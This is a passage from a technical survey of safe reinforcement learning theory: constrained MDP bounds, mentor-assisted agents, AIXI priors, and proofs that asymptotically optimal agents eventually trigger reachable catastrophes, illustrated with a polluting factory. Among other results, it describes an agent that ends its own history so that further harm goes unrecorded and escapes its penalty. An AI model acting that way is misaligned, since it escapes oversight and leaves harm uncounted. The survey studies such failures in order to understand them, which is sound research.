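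Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the budget can improve on this dependence. Part of the proof is a milder version of the two-valve argument. Two actions both earn well, but only one is safe to use freely, and the two possible worlds differ in which one. A policy that is safe in both worlds can use these actions only a fraction of order $d/\rho$ of the time. Each use provides information of order $\rho^2$ about which world the agent is in, so an episode provides about $d\rho$ on average. With the numbers above, the agent can experiment in about a tenth of the episodes and needs about 1,000 episodes to tell the worlds apart. It eventually succeeds because it can take many small risks, which it can't do with a valve that kills all the fish the first time.

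The agent may not need to know the cost of its safe policy in advance. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it first runs that policy until its estimate of the cost is good enough. The number of episodes this takes grows with the inverse square of the margin. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) doesn't require a strictly safe policy, as long as the distribution of costs stays the same. Regret and violation then both grow like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, even if episodes below the limit don't offset those above it. Over a million episodes, that is on the order of 1,000 units of excess harm.

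Real rivers have too many states to list, so the agent has to generalise, which makes safety harder to guarantee. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm with zero violation and regret of order $\sqrt K$ when transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) lets the agent learn the features itself, but regret and violation can then both grow like $K^{3/4}$. The violation bound also understates the possible harm, because the algorithm uses $2H+1$ runs per round, or 21 if an episode has 10 steps, and the bound leaves out the costs of the extra runs used to learn the features.

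Some guarantees apply only to the policy the agent ends up with. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the number is of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, the same as with no budget. If it may not exceed the budget, the number is of order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$, which is 100 times as many with 10 steps ($H=10$) and a largest margin of 1 ($\rho=1$). Even then, the agent may exceed the budget while it learns.

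Learning in a simulator would avoid that harm, but the agent would still need a lot of data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers a limit on the probability of a bad outcome and lets the learner test any action in any state. In the worst case, the number of tests needed to find an exactly safe policy grows as the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of tests. This holds even if every reward is zero and safety is the only goal.

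### When an adversary sets the costs

So far, the costs have followed a fixed distribution that the agent could learn. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) study the case where an opponent chooses the conditions at every step. On the river, this opponent could be an upstream dam operator who means no harm but responds to what the factory does.

In their example, each side has two actions. In a river version, the factory chooses dirty or clean production, and the dam operator chooses high or low water. The factory's long-run average cost must be at most 0, and a negative cost counts as a credit.

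| | High water | Low water |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty production | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Clean production | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

Suppose the water is low for a fraction $q$ of the time. A factory that always runs dirty has an average reward of 1 and an average cost of $2q-1$, so it meets the limit if $q$ is at most one half. If the water is always low, the factory can run dirty only half the time, and its average reward is 0. Mannor and colleagues ask whether a factory that does not know $q$ in advance can match the best fixed policy for the actual $q$ and still meet the limit.

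The dam operator can prevent this by repeating two steps:

1. Keep the water low until the share of all steps on which the factory has run dirty is at most 3/4.
2. Keep the water high for as many steps as it was just low.

If the factory respects the limit, the first step must end, because under permanently low water its share of dirty steps must fall to one half. At the end of each cycle, the water has been low exactly half the time, so always running dirty would have met the limit and earned an average reward of 1. But the factory's share of dirty steps was at most 3/4 when the water rose, and the high-water period makes up at most half of all the time so far. Its share of dirty steps and its average reward are therefore both at most 7/8. This shortfall of at least 1/8 recurs indefinitely, at the end of every cycle.

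The factory could have avoided the shortfall by running dirty during low water and counting on high water to provide credits later. If the water had then stayed low, the factory would have broken the limit. It can always meet the limit by producing cleanly, but it cannot guarantee that it will also earn as much as hindsight would allow. Mannor and colleagues prove that the most it can guarantee earning in this game is $1-q$, which is 0.5 instead of 1 when the water is low half the time.

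To get a positive result, researchers have to compare the agent with a weaker benchmark. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, compare it with policies that meet the budget over every window of $K$ steps, which excludes policies that exceed the budget for a long time and compensate later. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* compares the agent's reward with only a fraction of the best possible reward when an adversary sets the costs.

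### Delegating to an advisor

In a world with traps and no restarts, the agent can't learn to be safe by experimenting. Kosoy lets it delegate any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. In the two-valve example, delegating once would be enough, since the advisor opens the harmless valve.

The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that lowers the best value still attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with a probability above some $\varepsilon$. An advisor that takes the best action 1 per cent of the time and makes harmless mistakes the rest of the time is still sane, so an agent that always delegated to such an advisor would be safe but would earn little reward.

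The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing a Markov world and how the advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise it acts for itself. The agent updates its beliefs after every observation and discards any hypothesis whose probability drops below a threshold.

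On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent plans about 10,000 steps ahead, with $\gamma=0.9999$, these come to 0.1 and 10. If it plans 100 million steps ahead, they come to 0.01 and 100. So as the agent plans further ahead, it delegates a smaller share of its steps and does almost as well as the best policy, even if the advisor does not.

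These figures leave out large factors. The regret bound for any particular world on the list includes a factor of $N^{1.5}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses, so the bound is uninformative until the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead. The guarantee also allows a small chance of disaster, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis and then mistake a trap for a safe action.

Kosoy defines a trap in terms of the agent's own reward, so an advisor who kills all the fish may still count as sane if doing so never reduces the factory's earnings.

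### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make catastrophe itself the objective. At each step, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. Its payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these payoffs. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, the agent's regret is

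$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Small shortfalls at each step lower a product much more than they lower an average. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has an average shortfall of only 0.001, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37 per cent. For the regret to vanish, the total extra risk must go to zero, whereas the usual regret guarantees only require the average shortfall to go to zero.

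The agent never observes its payoffs, because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To reuse an answer, it needs to know that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ is used in situation $x$, the payoff changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, what the engineer did at a water temperature of 14.1 degrees should be almost as safe at 14.2.

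Even so, the general result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Plaut and colleagues prove this by representing situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and dividing that range into many equal sections. In each section one action is safe and the other is risky. Which one is risky is chosen independently for each section, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. Both actions are safe at a section's boundaries, and the risky one is most dangerous in the middle.

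Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. With $L=1$, it takes the risky action on about 450,000 steps, each with an average chance of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions, so that the agent can't ask in every section, but more slowly than the number of steps, because with too many sections local generalisation would make each mistake nearly harmless.

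### When the mentor can be learned

The mentor in that proof follows a policy with no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of two actions. Rules of the form "run dirty only if the water is above a certain level" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule runs dirty at one level and clean at a higher one. The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on a few cases. It also holds if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, and then an adversary may choose the situations.

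The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of policies that represents the class. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. At other times, it picks a policy according to the weights. It follows that policy's choice only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the harm from each one.

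If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. With one number and a million steps, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. Both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as $T$ grows.

The agent never observes its payoffs, so the choice of payoff does not affect its behaviour, and the guarantee holds for every payoff that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar bound for the sum of payoffs, so the payoff could be 1 minus the harm to the fishers at that step. The total harm the agent causes beyond what the mentor's actions would have caused in the same situations would then go to zero. This is close to what a lifetime limit requires, and it needs no cost signal that the agent could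 falsify. But if the mentor is a factory engineer who tolerates dead fish, the agent will learn to tolerate them too.

### From survival to reward

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't count the harm an agent does by bringing about worse situations. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues counts this harm by running the agent and the mentor separately for $T$ steps from the same starting point. The world is Markov, may be irreversible, never restarts and may have infinitely many states. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven now has a regret of $T-1$.

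The proof splits the regret into a part from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's own states and a part from reaching worse states than the mentor does. To bound the second part, Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how the agent's actions change the chances of reaching different states. They can choose these payoffs after the fact because the earlier guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs at once. An agent that avoids catastrophe under every such payoff must also reach states much like the mentor's. This step requires local generalisation to hold for the transition probabilities as well.

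The total regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question still go to zero, but very slowly when $n$ is large. If ten numbers describe the river, the formula gives questions on 53 per cent of the first million steps, and the share does not fall to 10 per cent until $10^{22}$ steps. The total regret may also keep growing, so if the reward is 1 minus the harm to the fishers, the agent's total harm could exceed the mentor's by more and more. This bound therefore does not guarantee a lifetime limit on harm.

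Compared with Kosoy's agent, this one can handle infinitely many states and needs no list of possible worlds, but it is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor. It also needs to measure perfectly how similar situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Assumptions and guarantees

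The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the world. Here $K$ is the number of episodes and $T$ the number of steps.

| What the agent can rely on | What follows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and one of two unmarked actions is fatal | In at least one world, the agent fails with a probability of at least 1/2 | Kosoy; Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
| Finite Markov world, restarts, a strictly safe policy and its cost | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability; regret $\sqrt K/(b-c_0)$ | Liu and colleagues |
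| The same, with a known upper bound on the safe policy's cost and rewards that may change arbitrarily | The same safety; regret $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$, which is the best possible | Zuo and Stradi |
| Restarts and a strictly safe policy that exists but is unknown | Net violation below a constant; regret $\sqrt K/(b-c_0)$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Restarts and costs with a fixed distribution, but no strictly safe policy | Violation and regret both $\sqrt K$ | *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* |
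| An action that always meets the limit, while an opponent sets the conditions | Long-run average cost within the limit, but in general not the best reward in hindsight | Mannor and colleagues |
| Finite list of Markov worlds, no restarts, a sane advisor | Regret and the share of delegated steps both vanish as the agent plans further ahead | Kosoy |
| A mentor and local generalisation | In the worst case, the agent keeps asking or almost certainly causes catastrophe | Plaut and colleagues (2024) |
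| The same, with a learnable class of mentor policies | Total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a question both vanish | Plaut and colleagues (2024) |
| The same, in an irreversible Markov world | Average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps with a question both vanish | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |

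## What Bayesian and asymptotic optimality promise about costs

The agents in the last section could rely on restarts, a safe policy, a mentor or a short list of possible worlds. AIXI has none of these, so any guarantee about costs has to come from its prior and the reward it maximises.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

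No cautious policy beats the policy of always running dirty in every environment. The two policies must choose differently at some point in some history. A computable environment exists that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that runs dirty at that point, and 0 forever to any other agent. The dirty policy does better there. The same argument shows that no other policy is beaten everywhere either.

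*From AGI to ASI* notes that the average reward AIXI maximises is also the basis of the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence. But the average depends on the weight given to each environment. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with one universal prior can score almost the minimum when the weights come from another universal prior. With suitable weights, doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

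### A clean prior and a dirty prior

The same proof technique can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Let $\pi$ be a computable policy, $\xi$ a universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ a small threshold. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays zero reward forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

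This mixture is still universal, because every semicomputable environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so the odds of $\nu$ to $\xi$ stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Deviating has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

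In the river example, let $\pi$ be "always run clean", which earns exactly 0.5 per step. The estimate of its value converges to 0.5 and is never zero, so some $\varepsilon$ lies below it at every step. With that $\varepsilon$, the agent runs clean forever. If $\pi$ is "always run dirty", the same construction keeps the agent dirty forever. A tax of 0.5 per dirty step, which was enough to make an informed factory switch, does not make this agent switch. It still earns 0.3 per step after the tax, and it never tries clean production because it expects that doing so would end all future earnings.

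A designer could use this by choosing a safe policy as $\pi$, but would have to know that policy already. The agent might also abandon it if its prospects became poor enough.

Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind such priors unnatural, but a rule that excludes them is hard to find. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a program for the original language needs at most 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is as simple as "always run dirty". Requiring short translations doesn't solve the problem, because the original language must still be chosen.

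### What a large penalty guarantees

To give AIXI a reason to respect a lifetime limit without an infinite penalty, suppose a designer scales total reward $G$ to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty $M$ if the event $E$, "total cost passes the limit", ever happens. AIXI then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[G]-M\,P^{\pi}_{\xi}(E).$$

An elementary derivation shows what this achieves. Let $p_0$ be the lowest probability of $E$ that any policy can achieve according to the mixture. A policy that achieves $p_0$ scores at least $-Mp_0$, since its reward cannot be negative. AIXI's policy $\pi^*$ scores at least as much, and its reward is at most 1, so

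$$1-M\,P^{\pi^*}_{\xi}(E)\;\ge\;-Mp_0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P^{\pi^*}_{\xi}(E)\;\le\;p_0+\frac1M.$$

This is the probability according to the mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that values in a mixture are weighted sums of the values in its environments. The probability of $E$ is a weighted sum in the same way, and one of its terms is $w$ times the probability in the true environment $\mu$. No term is negative, so

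$$P^{\pi^*}_{\mu}(E)\;\le\;\frac{p_0+1/M}{w}.$$

With $w=2^{-20}$, $M=10^9$ and $p_0=0$, the agent breaks the limit with probability at most about 0.001. With $p_0=2^{-15}$, the bound is about 32, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Raising $M$ does not help, because $p_0/w$ alone is 32.

In a universal mixture, $p_0$ cannot be zero, because the mixture includes a world where every step has a cost of 1 whatever the agent does. The agent cannot avoid breaking the limit there. If that world takes 15 bits to describe, $p_0$ is at least $2^{-15}$. A real river is far more complicated to describe, so $p_0$ will normally be much larger than $w$.

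Experience can improve the bound. A single step without cost rules out the world in which every step costs 1, and the derivation holds after any history if we replace $w$ and $p_0$ with their current values. Suppose clean production is harmless and the factory first runs clean for a long time. By the convergence theorem that Meulemans and colleagues restate, the mixture's forecast of the entire future under clean production approaches the truth, so $p_0$ shrinks to zero while the weight of the true river does not. With a large enough $M$, the bound eventually becomes informative. But someone has to know beforehand that clean production is safe, and the theorem does not establish how long the factory must wait. The mixture always contains worlds in which unavoidable harm begins later.

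A huge penalty also gives the prior more influence over what the agent does. With $M=10^9$, a difference of more than one in a billion in the probability of $E$ outweighs all the reward the agent could earn. A world that takes 29 bits to describe has a prior weight of almost two in a billion. If clean production breaks the limit in that world and dirty production does not, that world alone could make the agent choose dirty production.

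The penalty must also keep its full weight no matter how late the breach occurs. If the designer discounted it like an ordinary reward, with $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of a billion at step 3,000 would count for less than 0.0001 at the start.

### When the agent gains by ending its own history

The probabilities in a universal mixture can add up to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

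If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than that state, but it becomes the best outcome available if the designer writes costs as negative rewards. Suppose the factory's reward is minus its cost, which is 0.1 for a clean step and 0.5 for a dirty one. Running clean forever has a value of −0.1, while destroying the controller has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take an action that is certain to end its existence whenever such an action is available. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the same agent will avoid all such actions. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but only if the probabilities add up to one.

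If the controller destroys itself with the discharge valve open, the fish keep dying but their deaths no longer appear in its percepts. The penalty $M$ does not cover these deaths either, because $E$ only includes costs that appear in the history. An agent close to its limit can therefore avoid the penalty by making sure no further cost is recorded.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, since an agent given such rewards would destroy itself once it became able to. They acknowledge that such an agent would be a safety risk.

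AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, but it can't learn from its own death. Suppose each dirty step has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion that destroys the agent. Each time the agent survives one, the odds it gives this world over an otherwise identical world without explosions fall by a tenth. After 20 dirty steps, the odds are 12 per cent of what they were, even though the danger has not changed. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero for the actions it actually takes, even when the risk is real. If the worst spills would also destroy the agent, it will come to underestimate their probability for the same reason.

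### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may only mean that one of the programs in the mixture has stopped making predictions. They therefore consider treating it as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then judges each policy by the worst way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. They express this as a Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that do not add up in the usual way.

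If rewards cannot be negative and can be 0, the worst future pays 0 forever, so the result is the same as under the death interpretation. With other rewards, the two can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before it pays. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst reward that could follow is 1, because the example allows only rewards of 1 and 2. Let $C$ be the value of always choosing action 2. Half the time, the percepts stop and the agent counts on a total of 1. Otherwise, it gets 2 at half weight, followed by the same situation at half weight:

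$$C=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac{C}{2}\Big)=\tfrac43.$$

The agent now prefers the risky action.

The choice of interpretation also matters for costs:

| Interpretation of the missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Penalty for breaking a lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Ending is the worst outcome | Ending is the best outcome | Ending avoids any later penalty |
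| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | Ending is the worst outcome | Ending is the worst outcome | Ending counts as breaking the limit |

The second interpretation removes the incentive for self-destruction in all three cases. However, the missing probability then counts towards $p_0$, which weakens the penalty bound further. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

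### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

None of this makes AIXI explore enough to correct a bad prior. A different kind of guarantee requires the agent to learn to act well in the end, whatever its prior. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could still achieve in environment $\nu$ after the history so far. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

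$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap goes to zero with probability one:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big[V^*_\nu(h_{<k})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\Big]\;\to\;0.$$

AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, as Laurent Orseau showed.

A weakly optimal agent can make mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Suppose clean production is best for the agent, but it runs dirty at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These steps become rarer, so its average gap and average cost both go to zero. But if each dirty step costs 1, the agent still exceeds a lifetime cost limit of 500 at step 251,001.

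Strong optimality does not cap the total cost either. An agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ explores less and less but never stops for good. It explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the number eventually exceeds any limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) explains that exploring at random has an advantage because a deterministic agent must at some point start exploring with certainty, and its value drops each time it does. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

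### Four ways to explore

Thompson sampling works like Kosoy's agent without an advisor. It picks an environment at random, follows the best policy for that environment for one planning horizon, then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling's expected gap goes to zero in every environment in the class, but that it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The paper leaves open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal in their 2020 paper.

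An example adapted from Leike and colleagues shows how much harm this can cause. A factory has one familiar setting that earns 0.995 and 100 untested ones. One of the untested settings earns 1, and the rest earn nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$ and equal prior weights, a Bayesian agent such as AIXI stays with the familiar setting, because it would lose more by searching than it would gain from the extra 0.005. Thompson sampling tries about 50 bad settings on average before it finds the best one. If it plans 459 steps ahead, it keeps each bad setting for 459 steps. If those settings also kill fish, the agent kills fish for about 23,000 steps to raise its reward by half a per cent.

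Tor Lattimore's BayesExp normally acts like a Bayesian agent but explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. While exploring, it ignores reward and chooses the actions it expects to teach it the most about which environment it is in. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

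Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided it does not become more and more far-sighted. It considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length $m$. At each step, it continues a particular expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information it expects to gain from the whole expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue, because its value would keep collapsing if it had to finish every long expedition it began.

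In the first section's example, dirty production leaves a healthy fish count with probability 0.9 if the river is sturdy and 0.3 if it is fragile. If Inq considers both equally likely, it expects to gain 0.205 units of information from one dirty step and none from a clean step. With $\eta=1$, one-step expeditions alone give it about a 20 per cent chance of choosing dirty production. After two healthy counts, this falls to about 9 per cent. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. But the formula has no term for harm to the fish, so Inq explores a harmful action as readily as a harmless one if it expects to learn as much from both.

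The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* predicts its own future reward directly and chooses the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. With probability one, its gap eventually stays below any number greater than a chosen $\varepsilon$, which is a slightly weaker condition than strong optimality. The theorem assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. It also requires $\tau$ to be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$, which is 0.0001 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

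Random exploration at that rate never stops. With two actions, an agent that has learned to prefer clean production still chooses dirty production about once every 20,000 steps. If each dirty step has a cost of 1, the agent exceeds a lifetime limit of 500 after about ten million steps.

### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

Both definitions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent's value with the best value it can still achieve from its current situation. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 per step as long as its total cost is within the limit, and 0 forever after it breaks the limit. Before the agent breaks the limit, it can still achieve a value of 1. Afterwards, every policy has a value of 0, so the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value is zero from then on. An agent that breaks the limit is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment,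 and it would also have met the definition by staying within the limit.

Cohen and colleagues make the same point about traps in general, and Leike and colleagues note that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid them. AIXI at least counts the reward it would lose in a trap when it plans, although it may misjudge the danger.

Regret measured from the first step would include the loss. Leike and colleagues prove that, for suitable discounting, the average regret of Thompson sampling goes to zero if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has acted as badly as possible for a long time can switch to the best policy and expect almost as much value from then on as if it had followed that policy all along. An environment that gives no reward after a breach is not recoverable.

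## Why learning every computable world conflicts with a lifetime limit

An asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps, and the exploration that makes it optimal eventually leads it into any trap that stays within reach. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2020, in the paper that gave their agent a mentor (published in 2021). Their theorem has two premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
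2. In the true environment, which is one of these, the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

It follows that, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They had in mind the agent's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself. But the theorem covers any event, including the total cost passing the limit.

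### Events, contexts and accessibility

An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the fish count ever reaches zero. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the water above 20 degrees. A context is decidable if a program can always work out from the history whether the agent is in it.

An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if some decidable context $C$ keeps recurring without end and gives the agent a real chance of causing $E$ each time. More exactly, there must be a plan $\alpha$ (a computable policy that does not randomise), a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that

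$$P^{\alpha}_{\mu}\big(E\text{ happens within }k\text{ steps}\mid h_{<t}\big)\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever }h_{<t}\in C.$$

If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible, though it may still be possible. For example, if the chance of causing a spill halves every year, it eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$, and the spill then counts as inaccessible.

The No Heaven assumption requires that, with probability one,

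$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1.$$

The factory meets this condition because its reward never exceeds 0.8 per step. An agent that received the maximum reward of 1 every other step would also meet it, because with $\gamma=0.99$ its value would stay close to 0.5.

### Why the agent has to try everything

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could settle the question only by jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle every question of this kind.

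Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, had already used a world with a hidden reward to show that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose clean production gives a reward of 0.5 per step and dirty production gives none. With $\gamma=0.99$, a run of 29 dirty steps covers a quarter of the weight on future rewards, so starting one lowers the agent's value by about 0.125. A deterministic agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$. But another computable world is identical until the agent makes such a run after step $T$, which unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at least 0.25 below the best possible. An agent that randomises can avoid the problem.

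Cohen and colleagues generalise the construction. Take any plan $\alpha$, any number of steps $m$ and any decidable context $C$ that occurs infinitely often. Their "Try Everything" lemma shows that, with probability one, the agent follows $\alpha$ for $m$ steps from $C$ infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent completes the plan only $n-1$ times. Let $\nu_n$ be a world that behaves exactly like the true world $\mu$ until the agent has completed the plan $n$ times, and then pays a reward of 1 forever.
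2. A program can reproduce $\nu_n$, because it can reproduce $\mu$, follow the plan and recognise the context. The agent therefore has to become optimal in $\nu_n$ as well.
3. Take a plan of one step. The context keeps recurring, and each time, one more dirty step (or whatever the plan prescribes) would bring maximal reward forever in $\nu_n$. The best achievable value at those moments is 1.
4. The agent never takes that step, so $\nu_n$ and $\mu$ give it the same percepts with the same probabilities. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
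5. The gap between its value and the best achievable value in $\nu_n$ therefore never closes, which contradicts the first premise.

The argument extends to longer plans by induction on the number of steps. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often but all $m$ steps only finitely often, then it is infinitely often one step away from heaven in one of these worlds, and the same contradiction arises.

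Evidence does not free the agent from this, because a thousand failures of a plan rule out only the first thousand of these worlds.

The theorem now takes one line. If $E$ is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the plan that could cause it again and again, and each complete attempt succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The probability that $E$ has still not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most

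$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which goes to zero as $N$ grows. Even if $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01, the chance of escaping 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers only contexts that occur regularly, meaning that the share of steps on which they occur does not shrink to zero. The event then either happens or stops being accessible in such contexts. For example, if the chance to do harm comes up only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a weakly optimal agent can pass up every chance, because mistakes at such rare steps hardly affect its average performance.

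### Passing a total cost of B

The theorem implies that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either exceeds the limit $B$ on total cost or reaches a time after which it has no recognisable chance of exceeding it.

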